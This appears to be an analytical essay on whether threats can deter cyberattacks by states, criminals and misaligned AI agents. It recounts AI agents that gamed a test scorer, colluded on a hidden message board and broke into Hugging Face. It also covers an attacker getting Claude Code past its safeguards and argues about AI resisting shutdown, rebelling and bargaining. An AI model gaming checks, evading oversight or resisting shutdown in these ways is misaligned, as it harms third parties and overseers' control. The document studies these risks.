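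As Libicki points out, a state that excuses an intrusion by saying it went wrong also admits that it was intruding. For a government that has always denied hacking a rival, this admission may be worse than saying nothing.

International law gives the excuse little support when a state's own forces run the agent. Nayak and colleagues rely on the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's own. It makes no difference whether a person or a machine carried out the action. Under the same articles, a state is responsible even when its organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

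A state that works through contractors has more room to deny responsibility. To attribute a private group's actions to a state, the victim may have to show that the state had "effective control" over the operation. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, was not enough. If a state hired a company like QTFY's employer and the company used an autonomous agent, the state could deny controlling either the company or the agent.

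Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty that would make states responsible for their autonomous cyber weapons, but under their draft a state would escape responsibility if it could show that it had kept enough human control over the system and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. The draft's main rule also covers only harm that an agent causes within the limits of its authorisation, so a state could argue that the rule does not apply to an agent that exceeded those limits.

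A government could announce in advance that it will treat any attack by a state's agent as an attack by that state, even if the state calls it an accident. Other governments would then have a stronger reason to supervise their agents. But the government that made the threat would sometimes have to punish a genuine accident. Libicki warns that a state which confesses to an error and suffers retaliation anyway may feel entitled to strike back.

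### Escalation by accident

An AI agent could start a crisis by accident. Libicki describes how a spy might damage a system while stealing information or testing its defences, and how a state might retaliate in the mistaken belief that the other side had attacked first. The state it hit would see an unprovoked attack and might respond in turn. An AI agent could cause the initial damage while its operator was asleep, and two governments using agents to respond could retaliate against each other several times before senior officials understood what had happened.

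People can also see an attack where there was none. In 2008 the *National Journal* reported that a Chinese military hacker had apparently caused a blackout in Florida by mistake while mapping a power company's network. Libicki cites the official investigation, which found that a fault in the transmission system caused the blackout. Such stories will be easier to believe once people know that AI agents can misbehave.

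Governments still have strong reasons to avoid a war. Siebens and Pytlak observe that states design most of their operations to stay below the level that would provoke retaliation or escalation. Nuclear weapons add to this caution, since Libicki notes that a state that seriously damages a nuclear-armed rival by cyberattack accepts some risk, however small, of nuclear war. AI does not change what a government would lose in such a war, so fear of war should persist even if AI agents make attacking almost free.

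That fear could also limit how much freedom governments give their AI agents. The people behind the espionage campaign that used Claude kept the decision to attack for themselves, though perhaps only because the model made mistakes. A government could likewise require human approval for any action that might destroy data or interrupt a service. It would lose some speed, but speed matters less in espionage than in war.

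But fear of escalation restrains only the people who make decisions. It can persuade a government not to order an attack on a power grid, but it cannot stop an agent from disabling one through an unforeseen mistake. For accidents and rogue attacks, Libicki recommends diplomacy and plain speaking instead of guesswork and retaliation. That would require a government to warn its rival quickly that an agent was loose in the rival's network. Even OpenAI, which had much less to hide than an intelligence agency, waited weeks to tell the Australian authorities about the Medicare breach.

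## Can criminals be deterred when another attack costs almost nothing?

Criminals who attack for money should be easier to deter than most because they plan ahead. Planned crimes are easier to deter than those driven by addiction or sudden emotion, according to a guide to deterrence research from the Minnesota House of Representatives. But governments can't close a gang's embassy or tax its exports, as they can with a state, so they can threaten it with little except arrest and the loss of its money.

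Criminologists have thought since the eighteenth century that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence*, argues more narrowly that the main deterrent is the likelihood of arrest, whatever the courts do afterwards. This is partly because someone can lose a job, friends and social standing through an arrest alone.

The evidence that harsher punishment deters crime is mixed but mostly weak. Florida offenders face much heavier punishment once they turn 18 and move from juvenile to adult courts, yet a careful study of individual records found almost no drop in offending at that age. California threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with only one serious conviction. An experiment with unpaid court fines found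 that the threat of a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay when jail was imminent and nearly certain. Nagin concludes that making a long sentence longer does little to deter crime.

Almost none of this research concerns hackers. It probably applies to a hacker with a career and neighbours in a country where the police make arrests. It applies less well to hackers whose local police will never arrest them, because being identified then brings few of the consequences that make people fear arrest. In a bulletin based on Nagin's work, the National Institute of Justice, an American government research agency, warns that even draconian penalties do not deter criminals who think they are unlikely to be caught.

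### How often does cybercrime lead to an arrest?

In 2016 the FBI's complaint centre received 298,728 reports of internet crime. Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, in *To Catch a Hacker*, a paper from the American think tank Third Way, estimated that federal, state and local police made about 900 arrests for computer crime that year, or 0.3% of the number of reports. Only about one victim in six reports the crime to the police, so the rate for all incidents may be closer to 0.05%. For comparison, American police solved about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes.

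This estimate is rough because most of the arrests were for hacking, while the complaints covered many kinds of online fraud. It is also a decade old. According to the National Academies, nobody has a much better one because American crime statistics cover cybercrime poorly and efforts to measure it are fragmented. Complaints have since grown to more than a million a year. If arrests had stayed at the 2016 level, the rate would now be below 0.1%.

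The estimate also compares arrests with incidents, which differs from a criminal's chance of arrest. If each person arrested had committed 100 of the reported crimes, the arrests would account for 31% of those crimes. A prolific hacker could therefore face a serious risk of arrest over a career, even though the risk from each attack is almost zero.

German police rarely identify a suspect when a cybercrime is committed from abroad or from an unknown place. According to the *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, the federal criminal police (BKA) report on 2025, police identified a suspect in only 2.0% of these 207,888 cases, compared with 31.4% of the 126,034 cases committed inside Germany. Part of this gap comes from the categories, since an unsolved case is likely to be recorded as having an unknown location. These figures count suspects whom the police could name, many of whom they may never arrest.

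According to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*, the defendant in every significant conviction of recent years was in a country that cooperated with the United States. Most of those convicted were mid-ranking gang members. Ken Bagnall, who runs a security company that works with the FBI, told TechTarget that attackers consider how difficult prosecution would be when they choose their victims and place their servers. The threat of punishment does change their behaviour, but many respond by making themselves harder to prosecute.

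### A warning on the screen

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment at the University of Maryland that tested whether a threat discourages hackers. The researchers set up computers solely for hackers to attack and randomly assigned some to display a warning once an intruder got in. The first trial recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers over 131 days, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502 computers over six months.

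The warning did not make intruders leave at once or come back less often, but their visits were significantly shorter. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders carry on but limit what they do to reduce their risk. The warning shortened repeat visits less on computers with a lot of bandwidth, which may have been more useful to the intruders.

Shorter intrusions do not necessarily do less harm. In a later study by Maimon and other researchers, summarised by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, a warning banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed its file permissions. An intruder using an AI agent may also need only a few minutes, and may never see the warning if the agent does not pass it on.

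The banner did not make arrest more likely. The experiment therefore shows that an unsupported threat has a small effect, but not what effect a believable one would have.

### Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

The best evidence on believable threats comes from the market for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, where another attack already costs the attacker nothing. These attacks flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters launch them for customers with little technical skill and charge about $20 for a month of unlimited use. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam.

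*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied how police action affected the number of attacks, using five years of data from decoy machines that attackers tried to use and the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. Its statistical model allowed for seasonal patterns, such as the rise in attacks around Christmas. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examined a much bigger operation, in which the FBI and the British and Dutch police seized 49 web domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. The December seizures took half of the working booters offline.

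| Action | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Well-publicised court cases | No consistent effect | – |
| Closure of a hacking forum's booter section, October 2016 | Fell significantly | 13 weeks |
| British police adverts on Google, December 2017 to June 2018 | Attacks on UK targets stopped growing | About as long as the adverts ran |
| FBI seizure of 15 domains and three arrests, December 2018 | Fell by a third | At least 10 weeks |
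| First wave of seizures, December 2022 | Fell by 20–40% | At most about six weeks |
| Second wave, May 2023 | Little effect | – |

The adverts are the best evidence of deterrence because they left people just as able to attack as before. They warned people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. They cost a few thousand pounds, and while they ran, attacks on other countries kept rising but attacks on Britain did not. Many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal, so some may not have known they were breaking the law. Even so, telling them about the risk seems to have worked better than imprisoning someone else.

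The seizures mostly caused disruption. Over half of the booter sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second wave came back, typically within two days. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the December 2018 operation, also found that traffic fell only temporarily and that one service quickly reopened at a new address.

The reopened sites in Vu and colleagues' study had 80–90% fewer visitors than before, but the total number of attacks recovered within weeks. Many customers had probably moved to other booters. Still, users said in online chats that they felt less safe, and several waves of police action persuaded some operators to quit. Vu and colleagues describe the market as fairly resilient, even though they had an interest in the result because some of them helped the police monitor and rank the services.

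A 2025 post about the study, published on the Cambridge security research blog *Light Blue Touchpaper*, argues that police should try to keep the market unstable. If casual users leave and only committed criminals remain, it argues, "that alone would be a win". This is a sensible aim for booters, whose casual users cause much of the trouble, but it would help less against ransomware, where committed criminals do most of the damage.

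### LockBit and its successors

Ransomware gangs encrypt or steal a victim's files and then demand money. LockBit, one of the largest, took more than $500m from over 2,500 victims. In February 2024 police dismantled its network of servers across ten countries, and TechTarget reports that ransom payments to the group fell by 79% in the following months. That May, American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, whom they accuse of running LockBit. He is believed to be in Russia.

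The 79% fall overstates the success, because much of the business went to other groups. Researchers counted 138 ransomware groups claiming victims in 2025, up from 98 in 2024. According to the BKA, known payments to ransomware gangs worldwide totalled more than $800m in 2025, almost the same as the year before. LockBit was still the fourth most common type of ransomware in Germany.

The BKA's report describes several other groups that the police acted against, with very different results.

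| Group | What police did | What happened next | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8Base | Arrested four Russians in Thailand and seized 115 servers | Its attacks stopped | It lost its people as well as its tools |
| Hive | Took action against its infrastructure | It closed in 2023, and a very similar group, Hunters International, appeared the same year | Its members carried on under a new name |
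| NoName057(16), a pro-Russian activist group | Joined an international operation against it in summer 2025 | It briefly attacked German targets more than ever, with little effect | The operation provoked it |

None of these groups clearly decided that crime was no longer worthwhile. The closest case is Hunters International, which stopped encrypting files and relaunched as WorldLeaks in 2025. It now publicly distances itself from ransomware, but it still steals data and threatens to publish it.

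Victims have done more than the police to reduce what an attack is worth, by refusing to pay ransoms. Coveware, a company that helps organisations respond to ransomware, found that 49% of affected companies paid in 2021, 37% in 2023 and 24% in 2025. The decline began well before the police operation against LockBit, so that operation cannot explain most of it.

Yet attacking may not have become less profitable, because the victims who do pay are paying more. The average payment that Coveware recorded rose by 47% in 2025, to $662,944. Multiplying the average by the share of companies that paid gives roughly $135,000 for each company attacked in 2024 and $159,000 in 2025. These figures are only a rough guide, because a few enormous payments could account for the increase. The BKA expects gangs to make up for victims who refuse to pay by demanding more money and attacking more often. Attacking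 more often gets easier as attacks get cheaper.

### How far have criminals adopted AI agents?

So far criminals have mostly used AI to do familiar work faster. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis by the American think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by groups using AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025. Most of these attacks relied on existing methods, and the estimate does not show how many would have happened without AI.

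CrowdStrike expects AI to help moderately skilled criminal groups most, since they can check its work but lacked the staff to operate on a large scale. One of its examples is Akira, the group behind the most common ransomware in Germany in 2025. Novices can rent a malicious AI tool for as little as $300, but they often cannot tell when its code is broken.

In 2025 and 2026, one capable attacker breached nine Mexican government agencies, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop attacks and survey hundreds of servers. Claude Code refused at first, but 40 minutes later the attacker had got around its safeguards and begun the live attack. The attacker still directed every stage, and CSIS called fully autonomous attacks "largely aspirational".

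That judgement quickly became outdated. By November 2026 Google had found "exploit_agent", which attacks without human approval, although nobody has established whether criminals run it. The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, has no figures on how often criminals use AI. It seems clear that the tools for automated crime exist and that criminals have used them without close human direction in few known cases.

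Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* points out that the number of skilled people available limits most operations today. A criminal with sufficiently capable agents could attack targets across a whole industry in parallel rather than one at a time.

### One penalty for 50,000 attempts

Suppose a criminal's AI agents earn $100 from each attempt, after costs. Each attempt carries a 0.1% chance of capture, which lies between Eoyang and colleagues' two estimates, and the criminal would consider the penalty as bad as losing $2m. The expected penalty for each attempt is $2,000, far more than the $100 earned, so the attempt isn't worthwhile under the formula for an attacker's decision.

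Attacking is still a very bad deal if the criminal makes one attempt at a time and capture ends the operation. On average, police arrest the criminal after 1,000 attempts. By then the criminal has earned $100,000, but the penalty is equivalent to losing $2 million.

But suppose the agents finish all their attempts before the police can catch anyone. The criminal pays the penalty at most once, however many attempts there were. With n attempts, the expected profit in dollars is

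100n − 2,000,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt leads to capture.

| Attempts planned | Chance of capture | Expected result if capture ends the operation | Expected result if all attempts finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | −$181,000 | −$180,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −$1.2m | −$1.16m |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | −$1.9m | −$1m |
| 20,000 | Almost 100% | −$1.9m | About zero |
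| 50,000 | Almost 100% | −$1.9m | +$3m |

The operation is worthwhile for the criminal above about 20,000 attempts, even though prison is almost certain. Making capture more certain would therefore not deter them. A penalty ten times as severe would raise the break-even point to 200,000 attempts, but the agents might manage that many, and Nagin's evidence suggests that people respond weakly to longer sentences.

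Most real operations would fall somewhere between the last two columns, because the attacks continue for a while after the one that gives the criminal away. On average that is the 1,000th. If the police then need L days to make an arrest and the agents make r attempts a day, the criminal breaks even when

r × L = 19,000

A hacker who makes ten attempts a day would have to avoid arrest for another 1,900 days, or more than five years, but one whose agents make 2,000 a day would have to avoid it for only nine and a half days. OpenAI took almost that long to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and police would also need time to arrest the hacker.

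Speed therefore matters as much as cost. Even if attempts were free, a slow criminal who stopped at the first capture would need to gain more than $2,000 per attempt. A fast criminal needs only $100 per attempt if the attribution lag is long enough for the other 19,000.

The example may be too pessimistic, because courts can increase the penalty with the number of victims. A court ordered one of the men behind the Mirai botnet, which knocked many popular websites offline in 2016, to pay $8.6m in restitution for attacks on a university. But many hackers could never pay that much, and nobody can serve more than a lifetime in prison.

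Thousands of similar attacks would also give investigators more evidence and probably attract a larger investigation. That makes eventual capture more likely, but capture is already almost certain in the example, so the extra evidence helps only if it leads to a faster arrest.

The example also assumes that the 20,000th victim is worth as much as the first. If the early victims raise the alarm and everyone else patches the flaw, the later attempts may earn nothing. An operation that runs out of vulnerable targets after 10,000 attempts makes $1m and costs the criminal $2m.

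Someone could also halt the operation without knowing who is behind it. If a model provider noticed the misuse and closed the account after 10,000 attempts, the criminal would again have earned only $1m. An arrest a year later would still leave the criminal worse off. So slow attribution can deter a fast attacker, as long as something else stops the attack quickly and the police eventually make an arrest.

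### Many small operators, or none within reach

The same attacks could come from thousands of people who each run a few agents. This would help the police if the capture rates in the table held, because someone who makes 100 attempts earns only $10,000 and faces a 9.5% chance of capture. But the police could not arrest 9.5% of an unlimited crowd.

If police can make ten arrests a year and there are 1,000 such operators, each has a 1% chance of arrest. The expected penalty is $20,000, which makes the crime unprofitable. With 10,000 operators, the chance falls to 0.1% and the expected penalty to $2,000, so the crime becomes profitable. The break-even point is 2,000 operators, and each new operator slightly reduces the risk for the others. The BKA already finds that AI is lowering the technical barrier to cybercrime, which makes such growth in the number of operators more likely.

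However, the newcomers AI brings to cybercrime may be easier to deter. Many will be amateurs living in countries with working police forces, much like the teenagers who used booters, whom cheap warnings seem to have influenced. AI could therefore increase both the number of criminals and the share whom threats can deter. Professionals in safe havens would remain hard to deter.

Arrest is even less useful when agents can carry on without their operator. Nagin distinguishes deterrence from incapacitation, which prevents crime by locking the offender up. Imprisoning the operator would not stop agents that are still running on rented servers with working accounts, so the police would also have to find the agents and shut them down.

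Criminals still depend on other people, however many AI agents they have. They need somewhere to run their software and a way to turn stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money. The Hacker News' *One view on the scattered fight against cybercrime* (2026) reports that law enforcement is paying more attention to the laundering of criminal proceeds. Gangs also need partners who trust them. heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation* explains that the German police publicly name suspects to destroy their reputations among other criminals. The police can do this without making an arrest, but they still have to identify the suspects.

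AI may reduce criminals' need for partners. In slides about their booter study, Collier and colleagues recommend that the police concentrate on the people who manage the servers, because the work is tedious and low in status. An AI agent could do this work without getting bored. It could also replace a ransomware negotiator such as Deniss Zolotarjovs, whom an American court sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in May 2026 after Georgia extradited him.

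The people who handle the money are harder to replace, because a criminal who wants to spend a ransom usually has to exchange it with somebody. eXch, a cryptocurrency exchange that advertised its lack of checks on customers, laundered part of the money that North Korean hackers stole from Bybit. Police could not reach the thieves, but in April 2025 they shut down the exchange's servers in Germany and seized about €34m.

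## Can a misaligned AI system be deterred?

A threat can restrain a misaligned AI only by putting at risk something the AI wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best option for going rogue to its best option for behaving. The appeal of the rogue option depends on how likely it is to succeed, how much the AI wants what it would gain, and how much it dislikes the methods required and the result of failure.

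That is close to the formula for an attacker's decision, where R, the value of holding back, is the value of the best cooperative option. The main argument that threats could work is that an AI has a reason to hold back if it has goals, might fail if it attacks, and finds the alternative tolerable, whether or not it can feel fear.

To be deterred, a misaligned AI system would have to meet the same conditions as a human attacker. It would have to weigh consequences, have something to lose, know about the threat and believe it, control its own actions, and expect the defender not to punish it if it doesn't attack. The best evidence on whether AI systems meet any of these conditions comes from the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

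### Why OpenAI's agents attacked

OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents' attempts to pass a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

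The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had trained the main research model to be persistent. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to end up on the message board.

Training had also rewarded the model for going out of bounds. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unlimited privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

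METR had AI agents classify the reasons for joining in that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 of the attackers. The reasons included getting information about the test's automatic scorer or access to it in 97 cases, getting solutions or records of other attempts in 89, and helping other agents in only 21. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail, but they fit OpenAI's explanation.

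### The penalty the agents expected

The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. METR found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined it anyway. The warning did not stop them, but it did affect what they did.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check.

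An imaginary penalty therefore discouraged the easiest way to cheat, but the agents did not stop cheating. They looked for ways to fool the scorer instead, which led them to Hugging Face. Criminals respond to the threat of prosecution in much the same way when they move their servers out of reach of the police. METR did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so some agents may have risked using the calculated flag after all.

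Agents also weighed risks to their own results. One agent wrote a script to interfere with the scorer after the agent submitted its answer. It estimated that the script would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%, and deleted it minutes before submitting. Another agent tried to force its computer to reset and never came back. The other agents warned one another not to repeat the experiment and became more careful.

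Agents that thought they had already failed took more risks. Agents that had seen the calculated flag considered themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts. Other agents recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' tasks. One recruit still had a large budget left and hesitated to end its run early, but concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A rule that permanently disqualifies an agent for one offence gives it no reason to avoid further offences.

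So these agents weighed consequences at least sometimes, and an expected penalty changed their behaviour. But the penalty was failing a test, which mattered to them because they were trying to pass. The transcripts do not show that a threat of deletion would have had the same effect, and an agent's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts.

### A hundredfold fall without a threat

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its assigned task while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the production setup for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That setup includes a different harness and a longer system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). The prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds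 and avoid harmful actions.

This result does not show that threats work, because the prompt, as OpenAI describes it, contains instructions on how to behave, not warnings about what will happen if the model misbehaves. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear which change made the difference. An experiment on deterrence would vary only the penalty the model expected.

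The result suggests that the agents were not set on breaking into other people's systems. If better instructions are enough to stop an agent, nobody needs to deter it. The agents that would need deterring are those that understand their instructions but care more about their own aims, and the experiment provides little evidence about them.

A hundredfold fall in the number of agents that attack may also be too small when a developer runs tens of thousands of them. It would have reduced the roughly 700 attackers to seven, and a single agent found the working Hugging Face credentials and then the first way to make the company's servers leak data, although others helped turn that into a much deeper intrusion.

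### Penalties in training

A low score in training works differently from a threat, although people often call it a punishment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Training changes what the model is disposed to do without the model having to decide to be more careful, and can do so even if the model is unaware that it is being scored.

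Deterrence tries to change an AI system's estimate of what an attack would bring, without changing its aims. It can work only if the system understands the threat and is averse to the threatened outcome. For example, a government might threaten to delete an escaped model if it breaks into computers, hoping that the model will hold back even if it is still inclined to break in. Training tries to change a system's aims, as when a developer penalises break-ins in the hope of producing a model that isn't inclined to attempt them.

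Training penalties can also make a model disclose less of its misbehavior without necessarily reducing it. Google reported in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that a penalty in training had led a model to disclose fewer of its shortcuts.

Retraining can also serve as a threat. A system that wants its present aims fulfilled has a reason to avoid being retrained, because the retrained version might pursue something else. But the threat depends on the developer controlling the model, since the developer cannot retrain a copy running on somebody else's machines without first getting it back.

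### What could an AI system lose?

The obvious penalty is shutdown. Almost any unfinished goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, even if it places no value on its own existence. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*). Deletion is a worse penalty if the system expects that someone might switch it back on after a shutdown.

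By this reasoning, threatening to shut a system down may provoke the attack it is meant to deter, because the system may attack to prevent the shutdown. The threat also gives a system no reason to hold back if it will finish its task first. An agent whose task ends tonight has no reason to care about a shutdown next week. The ExploitGym agents knew that their runs would end when they submitted their answers, and some left scripts to send information to the others afterwards.

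An escaped system that supported itself would have more to lose, since it would need servers, accounts and money. But threatening to take these away would be a poor deterrent, because defenders would want to do so whether or not the system attacked.

### When shutdown is the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, so that shutdown would be no penalty. Its developers would create obstacles to shutdown and remove them in return for useful work. For example, they might lock the off switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the AI developed dangerous hacking abilities, it would use them to open the safe and switch itself off.

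Conitzer's version puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes. Any ability that worried the developers should be enough for the AI to break out of the inner sandbox, and once out it would immediately find an off switch. The outer sandbox would be as strong as possible. The AI could have a second goal of being helpful, which it would pursue while it could not shut itself down.

For an AI that wants to be shut down, the threat of shutdown is a reward, so S in the formula is negative. If defenders shut down every AI that attacks them, such a system can get what it wants by attacking. Earlier critics of the idea worried that a shutdown-seeking AI would manipulate people into switching it off, though Goldstein and Robinson do not think this problem is very serious. Threatening to keep the AI running should deter it, but defenders would be very reluctant to keep running an AI that had just attacked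 them.

The proposal relies on making shutdown easier for the AI to reach than any harmful alternative. That could make an attack pointless, but the developers would have to give the AI the right goal. Conitzer warns that the AI might delay its shutdown to make sure it would work, perhaps by creating other AI systems first. Training might also give the AI a slightly different goal, such as pressing the shutdown button without being switched off.

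### Does punishing one copy matter to the others?

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so deleting the copy that attacked may not be much of a penalty. Suppose 1,000 copies share a goal, and each contributes one unit of progress towards it. If one copy has a 10% chance of gaining 50 units by attacking, the expected gain is five units. Even if the developer is certain to delete that copy, its deletion loses only one unit of progress, so the attack is worthwhile.

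If the developer would shut down all 1,000 copies, a 1% chance of being caught is enough to discourage the attack, because the expected loss is ten units. But this threat works badly on copies that care only about their own tasks. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of attacking and the developer catches every attack. A copy that never attacks still has a 63% chance of being shut down because another copy did. It therefore has less reason not to attack than it would if the developer shut down only the culprit.

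After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models involved by 23 July, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. This was a sensible way to contain the danger, but as a punishment it would have treated copies that had no part in the attack the same as those that did.

The agents behaved as if they cared about more than themselves. About 95% of the attackers were copies of the same research model, and METR found they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One test subject went ahead with an experiment after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath", meaning it would have no way to recover its task. Threatening individual agents might have achieved little if they were willing to fail for the benefit of the group.

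Copies may also reason alike. Conitzer points out that an AI might help similar systems because its own decision to help is evidence that they will help it. If copies do reason alike, most would probably respond to a threat in the same way, so a threat that fails to deter one could fail to deter thousands at once. The copies in the Hugging Face attack did not all make the same choices, but more than 90% of those that had been active on the message board beforehand joined in.

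The threat of deletion is a weaker deterrent if an AI expects the next model to share its goals, because it then loses less by being deleted. A comment under *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay about bargaining with misaligned AIs, suggests varying the training data and its order between generations, so that a misaligned model and its successor are less likely to share goals.

### Hearing the threat, and acting on it

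An AI agent reads whatever it finds, so a defender could easily reach it with a warning left in a file or on a web page, but making the agent believe the warning is harder.

Carlsmith discusses this problem for promises, but much of what he says also applies to threats. Developers control most of what an AI sees during training and testing. They give it false data, stage opportunities for it to misbehave, and have sometimes offered it rewards they did not intend to give. An AI with this experience may mistake a real threat for another test. He recommends building a record of honesty with AIs and putting evidence in places that are hard to fake, such as official public records. The ExploitGym agents believed in a check that did not exist, which suggests that a published document can be persuasive even when it is misleading.

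Deterrence also requires an attacker that is able to stop, which is doubtful when hundreds of agents act together without anyone in charge. The most prominent organiser on the message board sent only about 10% of the assignments while it was active, and it was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. Deterring that organiser would still have left hundreds of other agents to deter. The agents had conventions for telling one another to hold or stop, so a believable warning could have spread, but they did not always coordinate well.

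### Would it be spared for behaving?

The threat of deletion may not deter a misaligned AI that expects to be replaced even if it behaves. Developers regularly replace their models, and they would have a particular reason to replace one they knew to be misaligned. Suppose an AI values being able to keep pursuing its aims at 100. If it attacks, it has a 15% chance of escaping, and its developer will delete it if it fails, so attacking is worth 15. If it expects a 50% chance of staying in use by behaving, holding back is worth 50 and it has no reason to attack. If it expects only a 5% chance, holding back is worth 5, so it attacks even though the threatened punishment is the same.

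Deterrence by punishment is least promising against AI systems that have already escaped, although these are the ones people would most like to deter. Few governments would agree to leave such a system alone in return for good behaviour, and it would have little reason to believe a government that did.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote the shutdown proposal, think the law should give AIs a better alternative. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they expect AIs with human-level abilities to have goals that conflict with people's, which would put the two sides in strategic competition. *Beyond Control*, an essay about their argument, presents the default relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

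In an invented example, peace is worth three to each side and war is worth one. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets four, and its victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, because it gets four instead of three if the other holds back and one instead of zero if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get one each.

Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law makes this conflict worse. An AI cannot own property or enforce a contract, so it has no lawful way to keep what it earns by cooperating. They propose giving AIs these rights, and the right to sue for harm, so that people and AIs can trade. If trade raises the value of peace from three to five, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Nye calls this mechanism entanglement.

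Trade does not remove the danger entirely. In the same example, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. The AI would have to trust that people would respect its rights, even after they found out that its goals differed from theirs. An AI capable of taking everything might also have no need to trade.

As Carlsmith points out, legal protections can encourage restraint even if every AI receives them, including those that misbehave unnoticed, because an AI that overthrows the legal order gets little further benefit from its legal rights.

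### Paying for restraint

Carlsmith would much rather reward AIs for cooperating than threaten them for refusing. He worries that AIs may have interests that matter morally in their own right. Developers create AIs and control their motives and options, often without offering them a way out, and he finds it especially disturbing to threaten them as well. He thinks any punishment should at least meet the standards people apply to one another, such as being humane and proportionate.

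He also has the practical worry that if powerful AIs also adopted the habit of making threats, people could be among the victims. A threat is a commitment to make someone worse off, even if doing so will serve no other purpose when the time comes. An AI might also adopt a policy of ignoring threats so that nobody would gain by making them. A government would then have to choose between backing down and carrying out a pointless punishment.

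These objections apply much less to disruption, such as switching off an AI to stop an attack, because it has an immediate purpose.

Several proposals would reward misaligned AIs for cooperating. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Such an AI might reveal its misalignment in return for something it wants. Developers may not know what that is, but Carlsmith suggests offering things that are useful for many goals, such as limited computing power. Developers could also save a copy of the AI and reward it later, once they understand it better.

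A developer has to avoid rewarding AIs that only pretend to cooperate, which it can do by rewarding actions it can check. For instance, if an agent had told OpenAI's staff about the message board, they could have verified the report immediately, and it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. *A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* adds that a credible deal could restrain an AI in a second way if the AI has some attachment to keeping promises, because attacking would mean breaking its word.

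How much an AI must be offered to accept a deal depends on its chances of getting what it wants by force and on its attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI might prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. If it turned out to be misaligned, a modest but reliable payment could dissuade it from rebelling.

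The table shows how much difference this could make. It gives the smallest share of the world's resources that an AI would accept instead of trying to seize all of them, assuming it gets nothing if it fails. The cautious AI values resources by their square root, so it needs four times as much to be twice as satisfied.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Price for an AI that is neutral about risk | Price for a cautious AI |
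|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

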